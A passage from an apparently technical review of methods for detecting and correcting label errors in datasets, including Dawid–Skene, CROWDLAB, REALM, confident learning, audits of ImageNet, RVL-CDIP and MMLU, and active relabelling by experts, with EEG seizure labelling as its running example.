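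The model assumes that raters err independently given the hidden label, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it the model's key assumption and a simplification of reality. Some items are hard for everyone, and Walter and Irwig note that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. Their labels then agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, so the model underestimates their error rates.

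Suppose that raters 2 and 3 from the first example learned from the same teacher and tend to make the same mistakes, so that they agree on 70% of items instead of 52%. Rater 1 is still right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Now $m_{23}$ is 0.40 and $c_1^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.064$, so the formula gives an accuracy of 63% for rater 1 and 82% for the other two. When rater 1 alone calls a seizure, the estimated probability falls from 80% to 8%, although allowing for the shared errors would give 83%. The model also fits the data perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the labels. Walter and Irwig raise this possibility for their own X-rays. Reader 2 may be less accurate than the others or may apply different criteria, but the figures would also fit if readers 1 and 3 share errors.

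With a fourth rater, there are 15 numbers to fit with nine unknowns, so a poor fit may reveal correlated errors. The fit still won't reveal an error that all the raters share. If they all mistake the same harmless patterns for seizures, the model will count those patterns as seizures and fit well.

### The classifier as a further source of evidence

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels, so it would give the same answer if every recording were blank. But similar recordings probably have the same hidden label, and a classifier can use this. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, replaced the overall frequency of a category with the classifier's probability $p_i$ for the particular item. With two categories, the odds become

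$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_j \frac{P(y_{ij} \mid \text{positive})}{P(y_{ij} \mid \text{negative})}$$

In the example, the raters' labels gave odds of 4 for a seizure. If the classifier's predicted probability of a seizure is 0.2, its odds are 0.25, and the combined odds are $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, or a probability of 50%. The maximization step then re-estimates each rater's error rates and retrains the classifier on the updated probabilities.

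Raykar and colleagues tested this on 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They simulated five radiologists, two good and three poor, and measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign region. The classifier trained on biopsy results reached 0.915, the one trained with their method 0.913, and the one trained on majority-vote labels 0.882. In a similar test, estimating the hidden labels and training the classifier together gave 0.905, while estimating the labels first and then training the classifier gave 0.884.

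The simulated radiologists erred independently and at fixed rates, as the method assumes, so the simulation was a favourable test. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions on MRI, the classifier's AUC was 0.879, compared with 0.828 when trained on majority-vote labels and 0.909 when trained on biopsy labels. The method's estimated labels were only slightly better than the majority vote (0.944 against 0.937), and 75 lesions are too few to give strong evidence that the method beats majority vote on either measure.

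*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) trains a single network to predict individual doctors' grades, rather than the usual average opinion. It doesn't explicitly estimate the hidden label. The data are photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists grade on a five-point scale for damage caused by diabetes. Two graders agreed on 55.4% of images, and a grader who saw the same image again later gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. The network has 31 outputs, one to predict the grades of each of 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for everyone else combined.

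On 3,547 test images, training on the doctors' average opinion gave an error rate of 23.83%. Averaging the predictions of the 31 modelled doctors lowered it to 21.86%, and learning a weight for each doctor lowered it to 20.58%, about 115 fewer errors than training on the average opinion. Cleaning the labels with an EM method before training gained only 0.09 percentage points. Like the comparison by Raykar and colleagues, these results suggest that it is better to keep track of who gave each label during training than to merge the labels beforehand.

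Three retina specialists graded the test images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, and none of their grades went into the training data. This makes the test fairly demanding, though its standard is still expert opinion. The weights also depend on opinion, because Guan and colleagues chose them so that the modelled doctors would predict the grades of other doctors who had seen the image. A doctor who was right where most others were wrong would therefore have received a lower weight.

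Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, offer a simpler method that works with any trained classifier. The authors work at Cleanlab, a company that publishes software for finding label errors. CROWDLAB takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities $\hat p_M$ and the raters' labels:

$$\hat p = \frac{w_M\, \hat p_M + \sum_j w_j\, \hat p_j}{w_M + \sum_j w_j}$$

To turn a label into probabilities $\hat p_j$, CROWDLAB gives the chosen category the share $P$ of labels that match the majority across the dataset, and spreads the rest evenly over the other categories. A rater's weight depends on how often he agrees with others who labelled the same items, $s_j$, compared with the score $A$ that someone would get by always giving the most common label:

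$$w_j = 1 - \frac{1 - s_j}{1 - A}$$

The classifier's weight is calculated the same way, from its agreement with the majority vote, and then multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

For example, let $A$ be 0.5, $P$ be 0.75, the average number of labels be two and the number of categories be six. A rater who agrees with others 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.4, and a classifier that matches the majority 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. Suppose one such rater says "seizure", while the classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to lateralized periodic discharges and 0.05 to seizure. CROWDLAB then gives the discharges 63% and seizure 27%, so the classifier's label is chosen over the rater's. If three such raters all say "seizure", seizure becomes the more likely label, with 46% against 40% for the discharges.

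Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, using labels from 511 people chosen mainly for being inaccurate. About 4% of the majority-vote labels were wrong. With the better of two classifiers, wrong labels were 13.8 times as common among the 500 labels that CROWDLAB scored lowest as in a random sample. The ratio was 12.8 when labels were ranked by the classifier alone, 4.2 when ranked by agreement among raters, and 8.7 with Dawid–Skene, which was apparently measured on its own consensus labels. When every image had about 50 labels, CROWDLAB had almost no advantage over rater agreement, with ratios of 18.7 and 17.9.

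Most of CROWDLAB's benefit came from the classifier. When Goh and colleagues gave all raters the same weight, the figure rose only from 13.8 to 14.0. This suggests that in a co-learning project with few labels per item, a good classifier may help more than a careful ranking of the experts. But the classifier learned from the same raters' labels. If the raters share a systematic error on items that look alike, the classifier will learn it too, and its agreement with them will look like independent confirmation.

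### One label per item

Expert time is scarce, so many datasets have only one label per item. Dawid–Skene can't work on these datasets because no two raters label the same item. CROWDLAB can score items with one label, but it needs other items with several labels to set its weights.

A classifier can still link the raters. If two experts label different recordings that look much alike, their labels should follow the same pattern, and a rater whose labels keep departing from it is probably less reliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply this idea to training language models on labelled text. They describe each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among $K$ categories:

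$$P(\text{label} = y) = \beta_j\, p(y) + \frac{1 - \beta_j}{K}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the language model's probability for category $y$, and $\beta_j$ is rater $j$'s expertise, which training adjusts along with the model. A label to which the model gives a low probability has less effect if it comes from a rater with low expertise. If there are five categories and the model gives the label a probability of 0.05, the label has half the influence on the model that it would have in ordinary training when $\beta_j = 0.8$, and about 6% when $\beta_j = 0.2$.

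With one label per item, REALM raised a model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% at spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, and from 84.2% to 87.0% at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. With every label for each Wikipedia comment, REALM reached 93.5% on attacks, compared with 91.6% for training on Dawid–Skene labels and 84.9% for majority vote. Across three datasets, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

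These gains are larger than one should expect with expert raters. Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool only from the raters who agreed most and least with the correct answers. REALM made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, in which trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions in online comments. The EEG experts whom Jing and colleagues studied are more like these trained raters in that their skill was similar, though their thresholds differed. REALM also gives each rater a single number and treats every error as a random guess, so it can't describe an over-caller. The largest model Ghiasvand and colleagues tested had 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

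Another experiment in the same paper tested what happens when most raters do worse than chance. Three simulated raters answered every question in a set about everyday physics, where each question had two possible answers. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Two raters who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as two good ones would, so from the labels alone they look like the experts. Models trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 35% and those trained on majority votes 39%, both worse than guessing, while REALM scored 65%. Since the labels favour the wrong answers, REALM probably did better because the language model had already learned enough physics to identify the better rater. This could help in co-learning too, but only where the model has learned something relevant from a source other than the raters.

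None of these methods helps much if one expert supplied all the labels. A classifier can detect some of the expert's random errors, but not a threshold the expert consistently sets too low.

### Tasks without a single hidden label

These estimates all assume that each item has one correct label. On ambiguous items, two groups of competent raters may follow different conventions, and Dawid–Skene will treat one group's convention, usually the smaller group's, as error. Walter and Irwig warn that observers who seldom agree with the majority may just be using different criteria. The estimated probabilities don't help distinguish hard items from items with no single answer, because either kind can get a probability of 50%.

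Learn2Agree, a training method for medical tasks that lack an objective ground truth, does not try to recover a hidden label. One part of its network, the classifier, learns from all the raters' labels. A second part learns how much the raters agree with each other, and its output steers the classifier towards decisions that fit that agreement. The classifier is evaluated on how well it agrees with the raters.

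This makes sense for a borderline EEG discharge that the terminology itself leaves open. It is a poor fit for a stretch that really is or isn't a seizure, because a classifier that has learned the experts' shared mistake would score highly for repeating it. Most datasets probably contain both kinds of item. Guan and colleagues' separate outputs partly help, because they preserve each doctor's opinion and postpone the choice of how to combine them.

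## When a model can correct the labels it was trained on

In HAMLET, the expert accepted the classifier's answer in more than nine in ten of its most confident disagreements with the labels, although the classifier had learned from those same labels. A classifier can correct its training labels because it pools information across them. Dawid and Skene's method pools several raters' labels for one item, and a classifier does much the same with single labels on many similar items. If the mistakes among those labels go in different directions, the overall pattern is more accurate than the individual labels. Language-model researchers study a related effect called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels.

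### Random flips and the best guess

Take two categories, with 1 for seizure and 0 for periodic discharges. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an item with features $x$ really is a seizure, and suppose the expert gives the wrong label with probability $\eta$, whatever the item. The label 1 can come from a seizure that the expert got right or a discharge that he got wrong:

$$P(\text{observed label} = 1 \mid x) = (1-\eta)\,p(x) + \eta\,(1-p(x)) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p(x)$$

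Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P(\text{observed label} = 1 \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $\eta$ is below one half, the factor $1 - 2\eta$ is positive, so both sides have the same sign as $p(x) - \tfrac12$. The more likely hidden label is therefore also the more likely observed label. A classifier that predicts the noisy labels as well as possible chooses the same category as one trained on correct labels, but with less confidence. At $\eta = \tfrac12$ the labels carry no information, and above one half the classifier chooses the opposite category.

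Suppose an expert labels 1,000 stretches of EEG that look alike and are all seizures, but mislabels 30% of them as discharges. A classifier trained on these labels gives every stretch a 0.70 probability of seizure, so it predicts "seizure" for all 1,000. Every prediction is correct, including the 300 that contradict the expert's labels, but the classifier's accuracy measured against those labels is only 70%.

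A co-learning rule that flags only predictions above 0.90 would miss all 300 errors, because a classifier whose probabilities match the observed label frequencies can't assign more than 0.70 with this much noise. If a classifier predicts a different label from the rater's with a probability of 0.97, either nearly all similar items have that different label or the classifier is overconfident.

In practice, a classifier can't separate the categories perfectly. Say that 800 of the 1,000 similar stretches are seizures and 200 are discharges that the classifier can't tell apart from them. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, so the classifier still predicts "seizure" for all of them and disputes 380 labels. Of these, 240 are wrong and 140 are correct labels on real discharges. The classifier is right on 80% of the stretches and the expert on 70%. With 600 seizures and 400 discharges, the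 classifier would be right on only 60%, fewer than the expert. The student beats the teacher only where

$$\min(p(x),\, 1-p(x)) < \eta$$

which means that the features it has learned must separate the categories better than the expert does. Items near a boundary often fail this test.

A classifier is least able to correct labels on rare patterns, because wrong labels are more likely to be the majority in a small group of similar items. If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, the wrong label is the majority 16% of the time in a group of five and less than 2% of the time in a group of 25. Having more categories helps if the errors are spread out. With six categories and errors divided evenly among the five wrong ones, the correct label stays the most common until the error rate reaches five sixths. If all the errors go to one category, the limit is still one half.

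### Errors that follow a pattern

This argument depends on three premises: errors are random among items that look alike, most labels for each kind of item are correct, and the model has not memorized individual labels.

A model can correct random labeling errors more easily than errors that follow a rule. Suppose two experts label the same 1,000 periodic discharges, and each wrongly calls 300 of them seizures. The first expert's errors are random, and the classifier predicts "not a seizure" for all 300. The second expert has a low threshold and calls every discharge above a certain speed a seizure. That rule is easy to learn, so the classifier predicts "seizure" for his 300 with high confidence and corrects none of them. Both experts have an error rate of 30%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to whether a model can correct the labels.

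The classifier determines which items count as the same "kind of item". A crude classifier that could not detect the speed of the discharges would treat all 1,000 as one group and, because 700 are labeled as discharges, contradict the other 300 labels. A better classifier would learn the expert's threshold and repeat his mistake, so a more capable model may not be better at correcting labels.

For EEG, both kinds of error are realistic, since experts change many labels on a second reading and also differ in their thresholds.

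### Memorization and held-out predictions

A large network may have enough parameters to learn both the common pattern and every exception to it. In the example with 300 random flips among 1,000 seizures, learning the pattern removes most of the training error. The remaining error comes from the 300 wrong labels, and training can reduce it by using details unique to each recording, such as a brief flicker on one electrode. Eventually the network outputs "periodic discharges" for exactly those 300 stretches. Its outputs then match every label it was trained on, so it flags none of them as wrong.

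The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which keeps an item's own label from influencing the model's prediction for it. The researcher divides the items into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the fourth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted by a model trained on the other three. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that the predicted probabilities would be over-confident without this step.

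Errors that the model memorized on other items can still affect its held-out predictions. An extreme case is a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training item. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the copied label differs from the item's own label 42% of the time, so the classifier flags 420 of the 1,000 seizures. The copied label is the wrong one in half of these cases, so the classifier finds 210 of the 300 errors and raises 210 false alarms. To do better, it has to average over many similar items, which is why it can help to use a smaller network or stop training early.

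Held-out items also need to be different enough from the training items. If two nearly identical stretches of one patient's recordings got their label as part of the same cluster, a model trained on one will appear to confirm the label of the other. Keeping all of a patient's recordings together in either the training set or the held-out set prevents this.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) turned these ideas into a procedure for finding label errors when each item has only one label. The procedure needs the labels and a held-out probability $\hat p_j(x)$ for each item $x$ and category $j$, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

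1. Set a threshold for each category. The threshold $t_j$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to category $j$ on the items that carry that label, a set written here as $X_j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x)$$

2. Fill in a joint count table $C$. For an item with label $i$, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there is one such category $j$, add 1 to the cell $C_{ij}$. If there are several, use the most probable one, and if there are none, leave the item out.
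3. Rescale the table. Each row should add up to the number of items with that label, since step 2 left some of them out. Dividing by the total number of items then gives an estimate of how often each combination of given and hidden label occurs. The cells off the diagonal add up to the estimated share of label errors.
4. Rank the suspects by the margin between the given label and its strongest rival, with the lowest values first:

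$$\hat p_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} \hat p_j(x)$$

Northcutt and his co-authors delete the suspected errors and train a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to categories that lost many items. In co-learning, the suspected errors go to an expert instead of being deleted.

The over-caller from the discussion of Dawid–Skene, for example, labels 95% of seizures and 30% of periodic discharges as "seizure". Suppose there are 1,000 of each, and the classifier can tell them apart but has learned his labeling rates. It then gives every real seizure a 0.95 probability of seizure and every real discharge a 0.30 probability.

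| Expert's label | Items | Threshold | Counted as seizure | Counted as discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 1,250 | 0.79 | 950 | 300 |
| Periodic discharges | 750 | 0.66 | 50 | 700 |

The table is exactly right. A real discharge that the expert called a seizure gets a 0.70 probability of discharges, which is above the threshold of 0.66. The estimated error rate is 350 out of 2,000, or 17.5%. A fixed cut-off of 0.90 would have caught only the 50 missed seizures. The ranking puts those 50 first because their margin is −0.90, compared with −0.40 for the 300 false alarms. An expert with time to review only 50 items would therefore see none of the false alarms, which are his most common error.

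The thresholds also protect against a classifier that consistently overestimates the probability of one category, because that category's threshold rises too. If the method took the most probable category instead, it would count too many items in that category. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table identifies every label error, even with imperfect probabilities, under two main conditions. The errors in the probabilities must be too small to move an item across a threshold, and each label must be more likely on items that belong to its category than on items from any other.

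The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the hidden category. An over-caller meets this assumption if he mislabels a random 30% of discharges, but not if he mislabels the fastest 30%. In the second case, the classifier will give those discharges a high probability of seizure, and their labels will appear as correct in the table. Northcutt and colleagues flipped labels at random within each category in their controlled experiments on small photographs, so those tests could not reveal this weakness.

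### ImageNet

The 2019 paper also reported naturally occurring errors in several well-known datasets, including ImageNet. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) then applied the procedure to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five online workers checked each flagged item they were shown, and an item counted as an error if fewer than three of them confirmed its given label. On average, 51% of these items were errors, but the figure varied from 15 out of 100 for handwritten digits to 275 out of 307 for audio clips. In the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, the method flagged 5,440 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the set.

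Those checks covered only flagged images, so the team also asked experts to review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images. The experts looked up unfamiliar categories and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for the workers. At least two experts reviewed each image, and the whole group settled the 23% of images on which reviewers disagreed.

| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
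|---|---|---|
| Given label correct | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| Other suggested label correct | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels apply | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label applies | 10.6% | 3.7% |

About 16% of the unflagged images had a label problem. Since 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points to the estimate, raising it from 6% to nearly 20%. Flagging saved work because flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a problem. But if the experts' rates hold for the whole set, only about a quarter of the problems were in flagged images.

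The 20% figure needs care because both labels applied in more than half of the unflagged images with problems. ImageNet allows one label per image, so a photograph of two objects has no single hidden true label, and changing its label would not fix the problem. If we count only images where the other suggested label was clearly right, the same rates imply that about 5% of the labels were wrong and that the flags caught roughly 40% of those errors.

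The audit also gives evidence that stronger models can learn systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet-large matched the original, wrong labels best, but ranked 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. A ResNet-50 had flagged these images and suggested the corrections, which probably favoured a smaller network of the same family and may explain part of the reversal.

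### RVL-CDIP

Errors in ImageNet were often hard to find, but classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP learned the errors in its labels. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, released through lawsuits against American tobacco companies and sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators did not publish definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote criteria for them and had seven undergraduates check every page over about two years. The project lead reviewed each label that the students rejected or were unsure about. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the students' agreement had a kappa of 0.74.

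About 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of the pages fit no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Most of the mistakes followed a clear pattern. Of the 3,878 relabelled letters, 84% became memos, and 87% of the relabelled invoices became budgets.

Larson and Leach report that confident learning fails on this dataset. A classifier trained on the labels learns the wrong convention and gives the wrong labels high probabilities. They blame both the frequency and the regularity of the errors, but regularity is probably the main cause. Random errors at a rate of 10.5%, or even 31.3%, would do little harm, as the example with 30% flips shows, but the same number of errors does much more harm when they are concentrated on pages that look alike.

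Published scores show how predictable the errors are. The best reported model matches 98.8% of the test labels. If about 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones, because it disagrees with only 1.2% of all the labels. If errors at the same rate were random, even a perfect classifier would match only about 89.5%. Some of the agreement may come from memorization rather than a learned convention, since 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

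For example, some scans in the collection show only a notice that the image is not available online. No category is correct for such a page, but of the 494 pages with the phrase "image not available", 375 are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 of these pages in the test set. Eleven of the 54 had some other label. Using the predictions to correct the labels would have replaced one wrong label with another on those eleven pages and left the wrong label in place on the other 43.

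The audit's standard is also partly a convention. Scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there, so a cheque labelled "invoice" is an error only because it is in the minority. A classifier that follows the majority would make the same correction. This would make the labels more consistent, but it wouldn't show that cheques belong with budgets.

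### Answer keys and knowledge from elsewhere

The physics questions in the REALM experiments suggested that a model can find systematic errors in labels if it has learned the subject from other sources. An EEG classifier trained only on one hospital's labels can't do this. Multiple-choice tests can be used to study this ability in language models, because the models learn mainly from other text and the answer key serves as the doubtful label. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes errors in MMLU, a large test on academic subjects. They range from copying mistakes, such as recording C when the source gives B, to questions with missing context. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reproduces an answer key that gives the destruction of the ozone layer as a "biotic factor" affecting population growth, although one of the other options is a loss of animal food.

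In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answer keys of 5,406 MMLU questions with the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remained unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer for the other.

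An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found 34 of the 63 errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. EconoTimes reports that the comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and that all twelve models disagreed with only 34 of them. Nearly every flag was right, but requiring unanimity would have missed the other 51 known errors, or 60%. If the published keys were in some models' training data, those models may have repeated a few of the mistakes.

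Models can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers on three medical question sets were wrong according to the key, as were 79% on a set of expert-level questions. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both differed from the key on a question about an image, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. Some of these shared answers may be correct, since the key can be wrong.

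When all the models disagree with an answer key, the key is probably wrong only if wrong keys are more common than mistakes that all the models share. Most MMLU questions are easy for current models, so when all of them disagree with a key, the key is usually wrong. Shared mistakes are more common on harder questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all disagreed with the key on 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107. The twelve models may have been wrong on the other 42, and the newer model may share some of their errors.

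Other disputed questions have no clear answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. For 13% of all the questions, at most three of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, that share was 53%. Such a question may have a wrong official answer or allow several reasonable ones, and the models' failure alone doesn't show which.

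## Sending doubtful labels back to the expert

A model's disagreement with a label can't establish which label is correct, so a person has to decide. How useful that decision is depends on which items go back for review, who reviews them, what the reviewer sees, and whether the outcome changes a single label or the written definition of a category.

### Which items to send back

HAMLET ranked disputed labels by how certain the classifier was. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, also considered how many reviews an item would need. They assume a fixed budget of reviews and try to end up with as many correct labels as possible. Reviewers can settle a clear mistake quickly, but they may split over an ambiguous item for a long time, so clear mistakes should come first. For an item with one label, the score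 is

$$\Phi = -\log p(\text{given label}) - H(p)$$

The first term is large when the classifier gives the label a low probability. The second, the entropy, is large when the classifier spreads its probability over several categories.

Suppose an expert labelled two stretches of EEG as seizures. For stretch A, the classifier gives 0.05 to seizure and 0.95 to lateralized periodic discharges. For stretch B, it gives 0.02 to seizure and 0.245 to each of the other four patterns. The first term alone ranks B higher (3.9 against 3.0), but subtracting the entropy ranks A higher (2.8 against 2.5). According to the classifier, B's label is slightly more likely to be wrong, but the four alternatives are equally probable, and the reviewers may not know which is right either.

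Different reviewers then label the top item one at a time until one label has more votes than any other. The original label counts as a vote, so one reviewer can confirm it, but it takes at least two to overturn it.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested this with simulated reviews. They had about 51 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and simulated each new reviewer by drawing one of those labels at random. The simulated reviewers therefore disagreed about hard photographs much as the real people had. The study also used 26,684 chest X-rays, about 13% of them mislabelled. To get 90% of the labels right, random selection needed 2.5 times as many reviews as their simplest classifier on the photographs and three times as many on the X-rays. In the study's best result, random selection needed four times as many.

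Subtracting the entropy helped on the photographs but made little difference on the X-rays, so they left it out there. They suspected that this was because the X-rays had only two possible labels, and the algebra supports them. If $q$ is the probability of the given label, then with two categories

$$\Phi = -\ln q - H = (1-q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

This falls steadily as $q$ rises from 0 to one half, so disputed labels keep the same order with or without the entropy term. Allowing for ambiguity this way can reorder them only if there are at least three categories.

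The team also tried a standard active-learning score, which favours items near the boundary between categories. Classifiers trained on labels cleaned with either score did about equally well (68.3% accuracy with the standard score and 68.4% with the team's own, up from 64.1% before cleaning), but the standard score led to far fewer corrected labels. So which items are best to send back depends partly on whether the aim is a better classifier or a better dataset.

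*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) describes an active learner that uses part of its labelling budget to label new items and part to ask the same annotator about old ones again. Early in training, it gives priority to labels near the decision boundary, because mistakes there harm the classifier most. As training continues, it shifts towards labels that conflict with those of similar items. With a simulated annotator who was wrong 30% of the time, the method had found 43% of the wrong labels on handwritten digits by the later stage of training, compared with 16% for random relabelling. The classifier's accuracy was 95%, compared with 88%. On small colour photographs, the accuracies were 47% and 43%.

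The two approaches differ on boundary items largely because they simulate people differently. Forhad and Shi's simulated annotator is equally reliable on every item, so a boundary case is no harder to settle than a clear one. Bernhardt and colleagues' simulated reviewers are less reliable on hard items. EEG experts are more like these reviewers, which is a reason to start with clear mistakes.

*Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use disagreement to choose which kidney biopsy images pathologists should relabel. Five medical students had drawn boxes around immune deposits in 1,112 electron-microscope images. Three senior pathologists supplied the labels that the team treated as correct, starting with 40 random images. The team trained one detector on the pathologists' boxes and another on only the boxes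 that the students and pathologists had in common. They scored each image the pathologists hadn't labelled by how much the two detectors and the students disagreed, and the pathologists labelled the 40 highest-scoring images in each of four rounds. In the remaining images, the program corrected simple errors, such as a deposit the students had missed, and sent the difficult ones to a pathologist.

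| Training labels | Detection score (AP50) | Cost, relative to full expert labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Students' labels, uncorrected | 48.4% | 3.5% |
| Corrected, images picked at random | 64.1% | 31.7% |
| Corrected, images picked by disagreement | 67.2% | 26.7% |
| Pathologists' labels throughout | 70.1% | 100% |

The detection score counts a box as correct if its overlap with the pathologists' box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The cost figures assume a pathologist costs ten times as much as a student. Picking images by disagreement gave a better detector for less money, but random picking achieved 15.7 of the 18.8 points gained, so most of the benefit came from having experts correct labels at all.

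Both methods depend on a model detecting wrong labels. In one of Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, 40% of the labels were wrong and the program chose a tenth of all the labels for review. Of the chosen labels, 97.5% were wrong when the errors were random, and 86.8% were wrong when the errors depended on what was in the picture.

Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, use the rater's record to find likely errors instead. The 751 raters in their data judged how well search results for music, videos and apps matched users' queries. The model predicts whether an auditor would overturn a judgment, using information such as the rater's recent error rate, experience and time spent on the task. Its AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for videos and apps, and checking the riskiest music judgments first made audits about 40% more efficient.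 In principle, this method can catch mistakes that a classifier shares with the raters, because it doesn't depend on the classifier disagreeing with them. But the model has to be trained on auditors' verdicts. The auditors in this study were close to being an oracle because they had helped write the guidelines, and seizure labelling has no comparable auditors.

### Who looks again

Asking the same rater again is easy, but it mainly tests for random error. If an expert changes his answer on a blind second look, one of the two answers was wrong or the item is ambiguous.

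Forhad and Shi argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is mathematically equivalent to asking several. That holds in their model because each answer is independent of the others. An annotator with a 30% error rate would be wrong twice in a row on only 9% of items. But an over-caller with a fixed threshold and the same error rate would repeat the same mistakes and be wrong both times on 30% of items. They also tested errors that always go in one direction, such as recording a 7 as a 1, and relabelling still helped. These errors still occurred at random, so asking again could correct them.

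A second rater can reveal a difference in thresholds, but not whose threshold is right. If the new label replaces the old one, the dataset may mix two thresholds. One precaution is to change a label only when two people agree. In *Improved Manual Annotation of EEG Signals through Convolutional Neural Network Guidance*, two raters re-examined roughly 40,000 short segments that a network had picked out, and judged whether each contained an artifact, such as interference from muscle activity. They agreed on 79% of the segments (kappa 0.54). They kept the original label where they disagreed or were both uncertain, and changed a quarter of the labels.

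A network trained on the revised labels fitted its data better than the original network had, and better than a control network trained with random labels for the selected segments. The comparison with the control shows that the raters' answers contained information, but the better fit doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate, because labels moved towards a network's predictions are also easier for a similar network to fit. A stricter control would have used raters' second opinions on randomly chosen segments.

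A panel can show how divided competent readers are, as long as its members vote before they talk. If five experts split three to two, the item is probably ambiguous, and "correcting" its label to the majority's choice would hide that. Such splits are common. Kong, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating crowdsourcing for ICU EEG annotation*, looked at the segments from Jing and colleagues' study that had at least ten expert votes. The leading category had more than 80% of the votes in only 35% of these segments, and the top two categories were less than ten percentage points apart in 13%.

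Expert panels are expensive, so Kong and colleagues tested whether a crowd could label EEG segments instead. In a phone-app contest, 1,534 non-experts and eight experts sorted segments into the usual six categories. The standard was the most common label among the earlier experts. Individually, the non-experts did worse than the experts. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's accuracy on other questions, the crowd matched the standard 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the experts, although it did worse on lateralized periodic discharges and on "other". A crowd could plausibly provide routine second opinions. But the app gave participants instant feedback based on the expert vote, which was also used to set the weights, so the crowd was learning to reproduce the consensus, including any errors.

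### What the reviewer sees

If a reviewer relabels an item blind and chooses the label the model predicted, his choice is real evidence for that prediction. But a blind reviewer may overlook the same detail a second time, when seeing the model's suggestion could have made him look for it. Showing him only the old label has neither advantage and will probably make him more likely to keep it.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used language models to choose the cases but hid their answers. Two education researchers were writing a codebook, a guide that defines each category and explains how to apply it. The categories were 29 things that maths tutors do in online lessons, such as giving a hint or praising effort, plus "none". Six models from different companies used an early version to label 6,595 messages from tutors. He and colleagues measured the models'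 disagreement about each message by

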